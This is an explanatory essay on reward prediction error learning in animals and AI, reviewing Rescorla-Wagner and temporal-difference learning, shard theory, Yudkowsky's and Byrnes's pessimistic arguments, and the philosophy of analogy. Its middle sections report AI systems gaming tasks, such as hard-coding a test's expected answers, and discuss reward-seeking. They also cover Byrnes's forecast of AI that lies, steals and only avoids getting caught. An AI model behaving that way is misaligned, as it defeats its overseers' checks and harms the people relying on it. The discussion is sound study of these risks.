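# Reward prediction error learning in brains and AI, and what it shows about how values form

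## What is reward prediction error learning, and what does it mean to have values?

Animals appear to learn from reward prediction errors, which are differences between the reward they expect and the reward they get. Engineers train many artificial agents with a rule of the same form. Some writers infer that trained agents will come to have values in the way humans do. The question is whether the shared learning rule supports that inference.

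A reward is a signal that a learning system treats as good or bad because of how it is built, such as sugar on a hungry animal's tongue or a point scored by a program learning to play a video game. The system's reward function is the rule that determines how much reward each situation produces. Evolution supplies this rule to animals, and developers write it for machines. Computer scientists call learning from such signals reinforcement learning, and much of the field grew out of experiments on dogs, cats and rats.

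### Conditioning and blocking

Early in the twentieth century, the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov found that a dog that had repeatedly heard a metronome just before being fed began to salivate at the metronome alone. In this kind of learning, called classical conditioning, the animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome, which arrives whatever the animal does. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike had studied another kind of learning, in cats that had to escape from puzzle boxes. He concluded that actions with pleasant results become more frequent and actions with unpleasant results less so. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) trace modern research on learning to these two lines of work.

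Leon Kamin, a psychologist at McMaster University, showed in the 1960s that frequently presenting a cue and an outcome close together is not always enough for an animal to connect them, as people had long assumed it was. *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) describes the procedure. Hungry rats pressed a bar for food. Now and then a cue came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second electric shock. A rat that fears the cue stops pressing while it lasts, so Kamin measured fear by dividing the number of presses during the cue by the total number during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of .50 means the cue makes no difference, and a ratio near zero means the rat has almost stopped pressing.

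One group of rats had eight trials in which a light and a noise came on together before the shock. When Kamin then tested the light alone, their median ratio was .05, so they had learned to fear it. A second group had the same eight trials, but only after sixteen trials in which the noise alone came before the shock. Their ratio for the light was .45, practically the same as the .44 that Kamin found in rats that had never met the light before the test. The second group had therefore learned nothing about the light from the eight trials. This failure to learn about a cue that adds no information is called blocking.

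Kamin's rats noticed the light, contrary to his first guess that the familiar noise held their attention too firmly. Across 153 rats trained on the noise, the median ratio rose from .02 to .15 on the first trial with the light added, before that trial's shock could have had any effect. In another group, the light meant that no shock would follow, and the rats began treating the combination differently from the noise after a single trial. They could learn about the light quickly when it signalled something new, but in the blocking experiment it was redundant because the noise already predicted the shock.

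Kamin reports in *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning* that early training on the light also blocks the noise. The effect grows with the amount of early training. The ratio for the light was .05 after no trials with the noise alone, .26 after four and .45 after sixteen. Blocking does not depend on fear, since a colleague in the same laboratory obtained very similar results with pigeons working for food. However, *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* mentions researchers who had difficulty finding blocking in rats.

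### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Kamin proposed that an animal learns only when the outcome is a surprise. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the proposal into an equation, which *How common is a common error term?* gives as:

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

In this equation, V is the associative strength of a single cue, or how strongly the animal connects it with the outcome, and ΔV is the change in V on one trial. The learning rates α and β depend on the cue and the outcome, respectively. The greatest strength the outcome can support is λ, and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. The difference in brackets is the prediction error.

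Earlier rules calculated a separate error for each cue. Rescorla and Wagner calculated one error from all the cues together, and *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* treats this small change as the critical one. To see why, suppose λ is 1 and the two learning rates multiply to 0.2. After long training with the noise, its strength is close to 1. When the light is added with a strength of 0, the total is still close to 1, so the error is close to 0 and the light gains almost nothing, however many trials follow. In rats without the early training, both cues start at 0, so the first error is 1 and each cue gains 0.2. The next error is 0.6, which takes each cue to 0.32, and both keep rising towards 0.5.

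Under this rule, a reward can even weaken what an animal has learned. Suppose an animal learns two cues separately until each fully predicts one portion of food, and then gets a single portion when both cues appear together. The animal expects two portions, so the error is negative and the strengths of both cues fall. Rescorla found this effect, known as overexpectation, in 1970. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* compares it to a barista who gets a dollar from each of two regular customers. When they come in together and leave one dollar between them, the barista expects less from each of them next time. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* takes overexpectation to show that unexpected reward, rather than reward itself, drives learning.

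The rule does not explain some kinds of learning. An animal that has met a cue many times with no outcome is slower to learn about it later. The rule cannot account for this, because it gives an error of zero on those early trials and so allows no learning. Dudhabhate and Costa point to evidence from Edward Tolman and others that animals learn about their surroundings without any reward. They also note that the rule does not represent time. It treats a trial as a single event, so it cannot represent one cue coming before another. Pavlov had already found that dogs learn from such sequences. After a dog had learned to salivate at the metronome, the experimenters showed it a black square followed by the metronome, with no food. Within ten trials the dog salivated at the square, which had never been followed by food.

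### The temporal-difference error

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two computer scientists, filled this gap in the 1980s with temporal-difference (TD) learning. It corrects each prediction of future reward using the reward and the prediction that come next. A traveller who expects to be home by seven, and hears at half past five that the train is late, can revise the estimate on the spot without waiting to see when the journey ends. TD learning does the same at every step. The error is:

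δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the value estimate of the present situation, a prediction of the reward that will follow. V(next) is the value estimate of the situation one step later, and r is the reward that arrives during the step. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 up to 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward counts for a tenth less with each further step of waiting. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* points out that an animal with a one-in-ten chance of dying at each step would have reason to discount its future at this rate. The result, δ (delta), is the TD error, which is what neuroscientists usually mean by a reward prediction error.

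The learner then corrects its estimate:

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

The arrow means "becomes". The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error added to the value estimate. The rule reduces to that of Rescorla and Wagner if γ is 0, so that only immediate reward counts, and the value estimate is a sum over the cues present.

Suppose a monkey sees a cue, waits through a delay and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let both estimates start at 0. The trial ends with the juice, so V(next) is 0 at that point.

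On the first trial, the step from cue to delay brings no reward and the delay's estimate is 0, so the error is 0 and the cue's estimate stays at 0. When the juice comes, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and half of that is added to the delay's estimate, which becomes 0.5.

On the second trial, the cue leads to the delay, which now has an estimate of 0.5. The error on that step is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the cue's estimate rises to 0.225. The juice then produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the delay's estimate to 0.75.

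On the third trial, the prediction error at the step from cue to delay is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45, which raises the cue's estimate from 0.225 to 0.45. The error at the juice is 0.25, which raises the delay's estimate from 0.75 to 0.875. With more trials, the delay's estimate approaches 1 and the cue's approaches 0.9, which is the value of the juice discounted by one step.

The surprise moves to the moment when the cue appears. If the cue comes at unpredictable times, the estimate for the period before it stays at about 0, so the error when the cue arrives is 0.9 times the cue's current estimate.

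| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error from cue to delay | Error when the juice comes | Cue's estimate afterwards | Delay's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After many | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

The error occurs at the juice on the first trial and at the cue by the end. The juice is still worth 1, but it no longer produces an error because the monkey expects it. Reward and reward prediction error are therefore different quantities, and the error is what changes the estimates.

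If the experimenter now withholds the juice, the error at the usual moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The delay's estimate drops from 1 to 0.5, and on the next trial the cue's estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.675. Recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys later showed a similar pattern, which is a large part of why the equation matters to neuroscience.

The same arithmetic accounts for Pavlov's black square. The square is followed by the metronome, which has a high value estimate, so the error is positive even though no food arrives. The effect should not last, because the square never leads to food. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* cites evidence that with enough repetitions animals come to treat such a cue as a sign that no reward is coming.

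### Policy and critic

The learner in the juice example only predicts, and the juice comes whatever it does. An agent that acts also needs a policy, the part of the learner that chooses actions. In one common design, a second part, the critic, holds the value estimates and is used to train the policy. After each action, the critic computes the prediction error, δ. If δ is positive, things turned out better than expected, and the training rule makes the policy more likely to choose that action in that situation again, while a negative δ makes it less likely.

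This arrangement helps most when rewards are rare. A chess program may receive its only reward at the end of the game. But a good move in the middle leads to a position with a higher value estimate, and the resulting error can immediately make the program more likely to choose that move again. Some designs have no separate policy and take the action with the highest estimated value. When the policy and critic are separate, the policy alone determines what the agent does, and it can run without the critic after training.

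### Value estimates and values

A value estimate is a prediction about reward. Values, in the ordinary sense, are what an agent cares about and pursues across situations. The two terms are easy to confuse, especially because reinforcement learning textbooks call the estimates "values".

Someone who books a visit to the dentist expects an unpleasant hour and then years without toothache, and predicts that the visit will be good for them overall. In TD learning terms, the visit has a low immediate reward and a high value estimate. But the person does not care about dentistry itself, and would gladly cancel if the dentist called to say the tooth was fine.

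The same person's concern for a friend shows up in very different circumstances, such as when they listen to a long story, drive to a hospital at night, or keep a secret that would be fun to tell. It also has a different object, because the person wants the friend to be well. Many people would refuse a drug that left them convinced and delighted that a friend was well while the friend was in fact in trouble, even though they could predict how pleasant it would feel. Good news about the friend matters to them because it is usually true.

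An agent can have value estimates without having values. The learner in the juice example ends up with perfectly accurate estimates but doesn't steer towards anything, because it has no policy. It also seems possible to have values without value estimates. Some engineers produce agents by artificial evolution, in which they keep the policies that collect the most reward, vary them a little and repeat. This process uses no value estimates. If one of the resulting agents reliably pursued some outcome across many situations, its lack of a critic would be no reason to deny that it had values.

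Learning from prediction errors may still play a part in forming values. Money is worth having for what it predicts, and most people treat it that way, but a miser seems to care about the money itself. Similarly, a child might first seek out a playmate because their company predicts fun, and years later give up a lot of fun for the playmate's sake. If that is how the friendship develops, prediction errors helped form a value, but they may not have been enough on their own, and the same errors might not have produced that value in a different kind of learner.

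This report examines an inference from value estimates to values. The inference starts from a rule for adjusting predictions of reward, which brains and some machines may share, and ends with a claim about what the machines will care about. Shard theory is one attempt to explain how a learner gets from estimating value to having values. In this theory, past reward builds up influences on decisions, and similar contexts later activate those influences.

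## What have people inferred about AI from the way humans learn values?

Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, published shard theory in 2022. It is an account of how values form in the human brain, but they also wanted to use it to learn about AI. Their argument is roughly this:

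1. A person's values form during life, as reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it.
2. Values that form this way attach to what the person was thinking about when reward arrived, such as food or friends, and not to reward itself.
3. Developers will train advanced AI by a similar process.
4. Advanced AI will therefore form values in a similar way, and will mostly care about things other than reward.

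The conclusion leaves open whether people would like the values that result. Pope went further in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He argued that the best way to give AI human values is to reproduce, as far as possible, the process that forms them in people. He compared this to copying a painting by hand. A photograph records the colours more exactly, but a painted copy may also reproduce things nobody thought to measure, such as the texture of the brushwork. Pope prefers to copy the process because nobody can list everything that matters in human values.

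To support the third premise, Pope pointed out that brains and language models had turned out to be surprisingly alike. He said that both get most of their abilities from predicting the next sight, sound or word, and that a small amount of reinforcement learning then steers those abilities. In the same interview he warned that deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial networks, is very hard to reason about by analogy, like quantum mechanics. He didn't think this warning undermined his own comparison, because he put human learning in the same category as deep learning.

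### The baby and the juice

Shard theory makes three assumptions about the brain. The first is that the detailed wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is close to random at birth, so genes cannot write specific desires, such as wanting juice or justice, directly into it. Pope told AXRP that genes do lay out the structure of the cortex, but that this layout holds little information about behaviour. The second is that the brain builds a model of the world by learning to predict its own sensory input. The third is that the brain does reinforcement learning. Genetically specified circuits beneath the cortex produce reward, which strengthens the thoughts and actions that seem to have led to it. Identifying those thoughts and actions is called credit assignment.

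Pope and Turner illustrate the theory with a baby and a juice pouch, an example that *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* summarises. The baby, which has an innate drive for sugar, waves its arms, happens to grab the pouch, and tastes the juice. The taste produces reward, and credit assignment strengthens whatever the cortex was doing just beforehand, including the activity that moved the baby's hand towards the pouch. The next time a pouch is in front of the baby, the baby is a little more likely to reach for it. After enough repetitions, the baby reaches reliably, but only when it can see the pouch.

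The baby then learns to bring that situation about. If it finds a pouch by turning round or crawling across the room, it soon gets juice, so credit assignment strengthens the turning or crawling as well. The baby's model of the world has also improved, and it now has a concept of a juice pouch as an object that stays where someone left it. Once this concept can trigger juice-seeking, the baby can look for juice that is out of sight. Pope and Turner call these influences together a juice shard. When the child later chooses between plans, the shard makes it more likely to choose those it expects to lead to juice. Pope and Turner describe this as the shard bidding for those plans.

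The shard forms around juice because reward can only strengthen what is already happening in the brain. When the reward came, the baby was seeing juice, reaching for it or, later, imagining it. The baby did not know it had reward circuits, so it had no thoughts about reward to strengthen. The juice shard would not make the child more likely to choose a plan that stimulated the sugar circuit without any juice. On this account, reward prediction errors could drive all the learning even though the child never wants reward as such.

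CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) uses friendship as an example. A person's reward circuits respond when a friend smiles, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. With enough repetition, this produces a friendship shard.

These stories are proposals about how values might form, and nobody has observed the steps in a baby's brain. Pope and Turner do not specify the learning algorithm, so their theory could still be correct even if the brain does not use temporal-difference learning. They also set aside learned reinforcers, such as praise or money, which become rewarding through experience, as well as imitation, culture, and the moral reflection through which people revise what they care about. If many human values depend on these influences, an AI could share the basic learning process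 and still lack much of what shapes human values.

Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, identifies another gap in the theory. As people get older, they become better at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new reward or punishment. The theory has no good explanation for this because it assumes that the circuits that assign credit are simple and fixed by the genes. Udell supports the research programme but thinks the theory is probably wrong.

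### What the theory predicts for AI

Udell applies the theory to both people and artificial reinforcement learners. It predicts that an agent's values will depend on context. Real tasks come mixed together, and crude credit assignment strengthens many things at once, so the agent should end up with many values that each reflect part of what its trainers rewarded. Each value should be strongest in situations like those in which it formed. Udell gives the example of a person who alternates between carefully avoiding bars and binge drinking. Away from alcohol, other shards outweigh the person's drinking shard, but the sight of a drink can activate it strongly enough to override them.

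The theory also predicts that values will form around things the agent has concepts for, because a network cannot have a shard for something it does not represent. Turner says learners reliably come to represent lollipops and people early on, which makes it easy to form values around them.

The third prediction is that agents will resist wireheading, which means triggering the reward signal directly instead of through the things that normally produce it. Udell points out that most people who know how strongly heroin stimulates the brain's reward circuits still don't take it. They foresee that it would give them an overwhelming desire for heroin, at the expense of everything else they care about. On this view, an agent's existing values can lead it to avoid a reward that would replace them.

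### "Reward is not the optimization target"

Turner defends this last prediction in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reward is better understood as whatever changes the agent's network during training. What the agent ends up pursuing depends on what those changes strengthen. Textbooks, by contrast, often describe a reinforcement learner as an agent that tries to maximise reward, and many writers on AI risk had concluded that a sufficiently clever agent would seize control of its reward signal.

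Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot is processing information about trash at the time, so each press strengthens its tendencies to recognise trash, pick it up and put it away. Later the robot works out that pressing the button changes its network. Turner sees no reason why it should then want to press the button, since its training has never strengthened any thoughts about doing so. It even has a reason not to, because pressing the button repeatedly would make it care about button presses and stop putting trash away.

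Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects as much as getting reward.

Another reply relies on mathematical proofs that certain algorithms eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. One of these, value iteration, repeatedly updates its value estimate for each situation from the estimates for neighbouring situations, so a large reward anywhere gradually raises the estimates for every situation that leads to it. If there were a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world, an agent that followed this procedure to the end would travel there to take it. But the proofs assume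 that the algorithm takes every option into account. A real agent that tried everything at least once would soon destroy itself, so Turner concludes that the proofs do not apply to real agents.

The evidence from people is less clear. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. His example of a task is eating pizza, and he says in a footnote that most people would probably choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He adds that pleasure and reward prediction errors are probably different things, so this does not make people reward optimizers, but it does suggest that they care about more than the pizza. Pope expects most people to refuse to press a button that would give them the greatest possible reward but kill a member of their family. They probably would refuse, but this shows only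 that they care about their family more than about reward, not whether they would press a button that did no other harm.

Turner's argument also covers fewer systems than its title suggests. He added a note in 2023 saying that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not give the agent a model of the world to plan with. People plan, at least for important decisions, so human behaviour is awkward evidence for a claim about agents without such a model. *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions the writer Gwern Branwen's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

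Turner has since withdrawn his argument that an agent would form its main values before it knew anything about reward, just as children grow fond of their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. He admitted in 2022 that he had not analysed language models, which are pretrained before any reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, mostly written by people, and some of that text is about reward and machines that seek it. A language model therefore already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, and training could strengthen thoughts about it. The model may also have learned from stories that clever AIs seek reward, and come to behave that way itself.

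Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it on its own. Language models often exploit loopholes in their tasks, for instance by writing a program that contains a test's expected answers. He does not count this as evidence against his prediction, because a model can exploit a loophole without having reward as its goal. He also acknowledges that different motives can produce identical behaviour, which makes his prediction hard to test.

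### Evolution or human learning?

Pope and Turner were partly responding to a much more pessimistic argument based on evolution, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Natural selection shaped humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives. Yet people do not try to maximise their fitness, and many use contraception. Yudkowsky concludes that even if developers train an AI very hard on an exact and simple target, it will not necessarily pursue that target once its circumstances change.

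He also explains why an AI's abilities might survive such a change when its goals do not. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which training can correct. A goal that merely coincides with the intended one during training causes no such failures, so nothing corrects it. Despite a similar mismatch in humans, behaviour stayed roughly in line with genetic fitness for tens of thousands of years, until technology advanced very quickly and gave people options their ancestors had never had.

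Yudkowsky expected critics to reply that AI training works differently from evolution. He answered that evolution is the only known case in which an outside optimization process has produced general intelligence, so it deserves more weight than any other comparison. He and Nate Soares returned to the subject in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, acknowledges differences between evolution and AI training but maintains that both blindly adjust a system's inner workings until it behaves as required.

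Pope gave five reasons for learning from human development instead:

- AI training resembles human learning more closely. Evolution changes genes, which specify a way of learning, which in turn shapes a mind. Gradient descent, which trains an artificial network by repeatedly making small adjustments to its connections, shapes the AI's thinking directly. The genome also has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain or a large network.
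- There is more evidence. Billions of people have formed values, while the human species evolved only once.
- People differ in how they learn, in what they find rewarding and in what they experience, so they cover a wider range of possible learning processes than a single evolutionary history does.
- Scientists can observe and experiment on people who are learning now, whereas they know little about the pressures on early humans.
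- Evolution had almost no chance of making people care about genetic fitness. Early humans had no concept of it, so none of them could come to value it, and selection had no differences between them to work on.

The last reason directly answers Yudkowsky's example. It offers some hope for AI, because a language model can have a concept of what its developers want, whereas no early human had a concept of genetic fitness. But a model can have that concept without caring about what its developers want. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* argues that an AI could predict friendly behaviour without becoming friendly, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk.

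The large number of people also adds little evidence about a learner with a very different reward function, because almost all people have similar brains and innate drives. Pope concedes that humans occupy a tiny region of the space of possible minds, but he thinks evolution provides evidence about an even smaller region.

The two sides agree more than their argument suggests. Turner describes human values as billions of cases in which a learner failed to adopt the target of its own reward system, and Pope does not claim that people pursue what their brains reward. Human learning therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that training on a target need not produce an agent that pursues it. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can predict what the agent will pursue instead. Pope sees a clear connection between the experiences people have found rewarding and what they care about. For example,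 someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a future without them, and Pope doubts that gaining much more power would change this.

He estimated that about 60% of the evidence on how training targets relate to learned values came from human learning and about 4% from evolution. The remaining 36% came from sources including economics, politics, the ecology of microbes and experiments in machine learning. He said he had not thought very deeply about these numbers. In a later note, he wrote that he had learned more about deep learning and had shifted "quite a lot" of weight towards current results in machine learning. He gave no new percentages, but after this shift his argument relies less on the comparison with humans.

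Pope's reasoning also depends on more than a shared learning rule. He argues that a person's values depend on how their brain learns, what it finds rewarding and what they experience. Once we know all three, he argues, we learn nothing more about the person's values from the fact that evolution built the brain. He describes AI the same way, with a learning process, a reward function and a training environment. Even if an AI's learning process were identical to a brain's, its reward function and training environment could differ from a person's rewards and experiences.

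### The opposite forecast from the same premise

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, also argues that AI training is more like human learning than like evolution, and Pope refers readers to him for the more detailed case. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, Byrnes describes the brain as a reinforcement learner that plans with a model of the world. He traces all human desires, including the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to an innate reward function. Yet he expects an AI that learned this way to be ruthless by default, lying and stealing whenever that helped it and not caring whether people lived or died.

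Byrnes sets out his reasons in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. An AI that could run a company for years or found a new science could not be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. Byrnes thinks there are only two realistic explanations, which are that the AI might imitate people who already know what to do, or that it might have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them. Algorithms that search this way look for anything that achieves the objective, including methods their designers would hate. Byrnes argues that such an algorithm would turn a rule that lying is bad into a rule that getting caught is bad.

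People are a counterexample, since they learn from reward and many of them are kind. Byrnes attributes their kindness to social instincts that evolution built into the human reward function. He calls the usual reward functions in AI "behaviorist", meaning that they respond to an agent's actions and the results, but not to its thoughts. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* applies the term both to game scores and to systems trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. He thinks the human reward function also responds to a person's thoughts, including thoughts about other people.

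The example of a smile illustrates the disagreement. In CHAI's version, a person whose reward circuits respond to a friend's smile comes to value the friendship. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes considers an AI that gets reward when its supervisor smiles, and predicts that it will want the supervisor to smile, whether or not the AI is being nice. A smile is an easy concept to learn, comes immediately before the reward, and matches the reward more closely than niceness does. Shard theory, too, holds that reward strengthens whatever the learner was attending to at the time, so it alone does not rule out Byrnes's prediction. The AI's values would depend on what it was thinking about when the supervisor smiled, and on what else its reward function responded to.

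Byrnes accepts that a trained agent may not literally maximise its reward and may have a mixture of values, but he does not find this reassuring. An AI that wanted paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips, because neither would care about people. Even if an AI's values are varied and attached to real things, as shard theory predicts, they may not include concern for people.

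Byrnes makes an exception for today's language models because he believes they get most of their abilities from imitating people. A reader of his 2026 essay objected that developers are training these models with more and more reinforcement learning, and that a model that starts by imitating people might keep human-like goals as it improves. Byrnes replied that the influence of pretraining would fade if models kept learning long enough without new human data, because something would have to select which new ideas to keep. He expects that selection to depend on whether the ideas achieve results, which he thinks would make the models ruthless.

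Byrnes shares Yudkowsky's pessimism, but in *Foom & Doom 2* he lists the evolution analogy among their disagreements. He bases his forecast on the human brain, the same evidence that Pope and Turner find encouraging. He thinks a safe design for a brain-like AI probably exists, and he studies how the brain produces compassion in the hope of finding one. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines researchers who have built a ruthless brain-like AI and ask him what reward function to write instead, a question he is still working on.

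## When does a shared mechanism justify an inference from one system to another?

Pope and Byrnes both start from how people learn but reach opposite forecasts for AI. Each applies something he believes about brains to machines because the two share a feature. Philosophers call this an argument by analogy, and they have been trying to work out when such arguments succeed since Aristotle.

In the simplest form of this inference, which George Joyce gives in a logic textbook published in 1936, one thing has a property, a second thing resembles it in some other respect, and so the second thing has the property too. Applied to AI, the argument would be that people learn from reward prediction errors and come to care about things other than reward, some AI systems also learn from reward prediction errors, and so those systems will come to care about things other than reward. Pope's argument has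 more steps, but it still needs something to justify the last one, from people to AI systems.

### Why resemblance is not enough

In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, lists cases where the bare version led people to false conclusions. The moon has depressions that look like the earth's seas, but they contain no water. Heat moves from hotter regions to colder ones much as a fluid flows, and in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries this resemblance led physicists to conclude that heat is a substance whose total amount never changes. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat and work can be converted into each other, so the amount of heat does change. Later physicists found that heat is energy spread in a disorderly way over the many parts of ordinary matter, not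 a substance.

The mistake about heat is the more instructive of the two because the resemblance was not superficial. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) points out that the laws of heat flow and fluid flow have the same mathematical form. A physicist could use the shared equation to predict how heat would spread through a metal bar. But the equation describes only how heat flows, so it could not show that heat was a substance.

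Joyce saw that his rule allowed too much, so he added that the shared feature must be causally connected with the property being inferred. Norton replies that this requirement would not have prevented the mistakes, because water is causally connected with seas and yet there is none on the moon.

The strength of an inference from one system to another depends on more than how similar they are. *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (Davies and Russell, 1987) gives the example of red robins. Someone who has examined one robin can expect the next one to have legs longer than its beak, but not to have the same scratch on its beak, even though the two birds are equally similar in both cases. A closer resemblance can even make a conclusion less likely. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago,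 which made it less like Antarctica than it is today but a better place for life.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed setting out an analogy as a table with one column for each system. The rows show resemblances between the systems, and the columns show connections within each system, which Hesse took to be causal. She allowed an inference that the second system shares a property of the first only if the two have observable features in common, those features are causally connected to that property in the first system, and the systems are not known to differ in anything essential. The philosopher Paul Bartha thinks these conditions exclude too many good analogical arguments, including all those in mathematics. He also allows the connection in the first system to be a proof, an explanation or a correlation. He requires the person making the argument to state that connection clearly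 and to know of no critical difference that would stop it from holding in the second system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both accounts.

### Norton's alternative

Norton thinks that no general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, however many conditions philosophers add to it. His reason comes from a wider theory of evidence, set out in *A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2003), which compares two inferences. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. The two inferences have the same form, but chemists rely on the first and nobody should rely on the second. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties, whereas "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons. The first inference is good because of this fact about elements,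 which logic alone could not have supplied.

Norton treats analogies in the same way. In his view, a fact that covers both systems justifies an inference from one to the other. He calls this the fact of analogy. It often starts as a conjecture, which scientists test like any other claim about the world.

His simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon, published in 1610. Through his telescope, Galileo watched the line between the moon's bright and dark parts. Points of light appeared in the dark part, grew, and joined the bright part as the line advanced. On earth, the rising sun lights the mountain tops while the plains are still dark, so Galileo concluded that the points of light were mountain tops too.

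In Norton's reconstruction, the fact of analogy is that straight rays of sunlight form the moving dark patterns on the moon, just as they form shadows on earth. The heights of the moon's mountains can then be calculated with geometry. A peak that has just lit up must lie on a straight ray that grazes the moon's surface at the line between light and dark. Galileo saw some peaks light up more than a twentieth of the moon's diameter beyond that line. If the moon's radius is about 1,000 miles, such a peak is about 100 miles past the line, and by Pythagoras's theorem its distance from the moon's centre is √(1,000² + 100²), or about 1,005 miles. The peak is therefore about five miles high, close to Galileo's figure of four.

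This argument depends little on the earth. Norton remarks that Galileo could have thought instead of a person's head turning in a lantern-lit room, where the tip of the nose catches the light first. The risk is that the dark patterns may not be shadows. Galileo suspected that a dense substance covered the moon, and he had to assume that it did not bend the light enough to create bright spots like mirages. The fact about shadows concerns only light and shape, so the analogy between the earth and the moon is good for inferring the shape of the moon's surface but bad for inferring lunar seas.

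### When the mechanism itself is shared

Norton's next example is closer to the comparison between brains and AI, because it concerns two processes that seem to share a mechanism. Hot gas flowing through a tube loses momentum through friction with the wall and also loses heat to it. If the flow is turbulent, eddies carry gas, along with its momentum and heat, back and forth between the middle of the tube and the wall. The Reynolds analogy is the claim that the same mechanism transfers both momentum and heat.

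Engineers turn this into an equation by writing the rate of loss, for each unit of wall area, as a coefficient multiplied by the difference in concentration between the fluid and the wall. For momentum, the coefficient works out at fv/8, where v is the average speed of the flow and f is the friction factor, which measures the pressure needed to keep the fluid moving. For heat, it is St × v, where St is the Stanton number, a measure of how fast heat passes to the wall. If the mechanism is the same, the two coefficients should be equal. The speed then cancels out, leaving:

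f/8 = St

If f is 0.02, for example, St should be 0.0025. This would be useful because pressure is easier to measure than heat transfer.

The equation holds only roughly, and only for gases in turbulent flow. It fails for liquids and in laminar flow, in which a fluid moves along smooth, regular lines without eddies. Norton stresses that engineers found these limits by measuring friction and heat transfer and checking whether the equation held, not by weighing similarities against differences.

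A similarity between two systems may also support some conclusions about them but not others. In the 1930s physicists modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, held together by something like surface tension. The model explained well when a nucleus becomes unstable enough to split, but it predicted energy levels that were too far apart. A shared learning rule might likewise be a good guide to how an AI's predictions change but a poor one to what the AI comes to care about.

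### Bartha's objection

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that there is no universal rule and accepts Norton's account of Galileo and Reynolds. But he argues that in many good analogies the fact of analogy comes at the end of the reasoning. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which makes it plausible that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. People can see this without knowing a general theorem that covers both cases. Once they have the theorem, the result about the cube is a special case of it, and they no longer need the analogy. Norton treats the fact of analogy as the engine of the reasoning, but Bartha compares it in such cases to a magnet that draws the reasoning forward.

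His example from physics is the light that hydrogen gives off, which contains only certain frequencies. Some nineteenth-century physicists noticed that a tuning fork or a string also vibrates only at certain frequencies, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies of the light. Apart from the analogy, they had no evidence that atoms behaved like tuning forks, which was what they hoped to find out. Bartha thinks the idea was reasonable to pursue, although it turned out to be wrong. On Norton's account, the inference had no justification.

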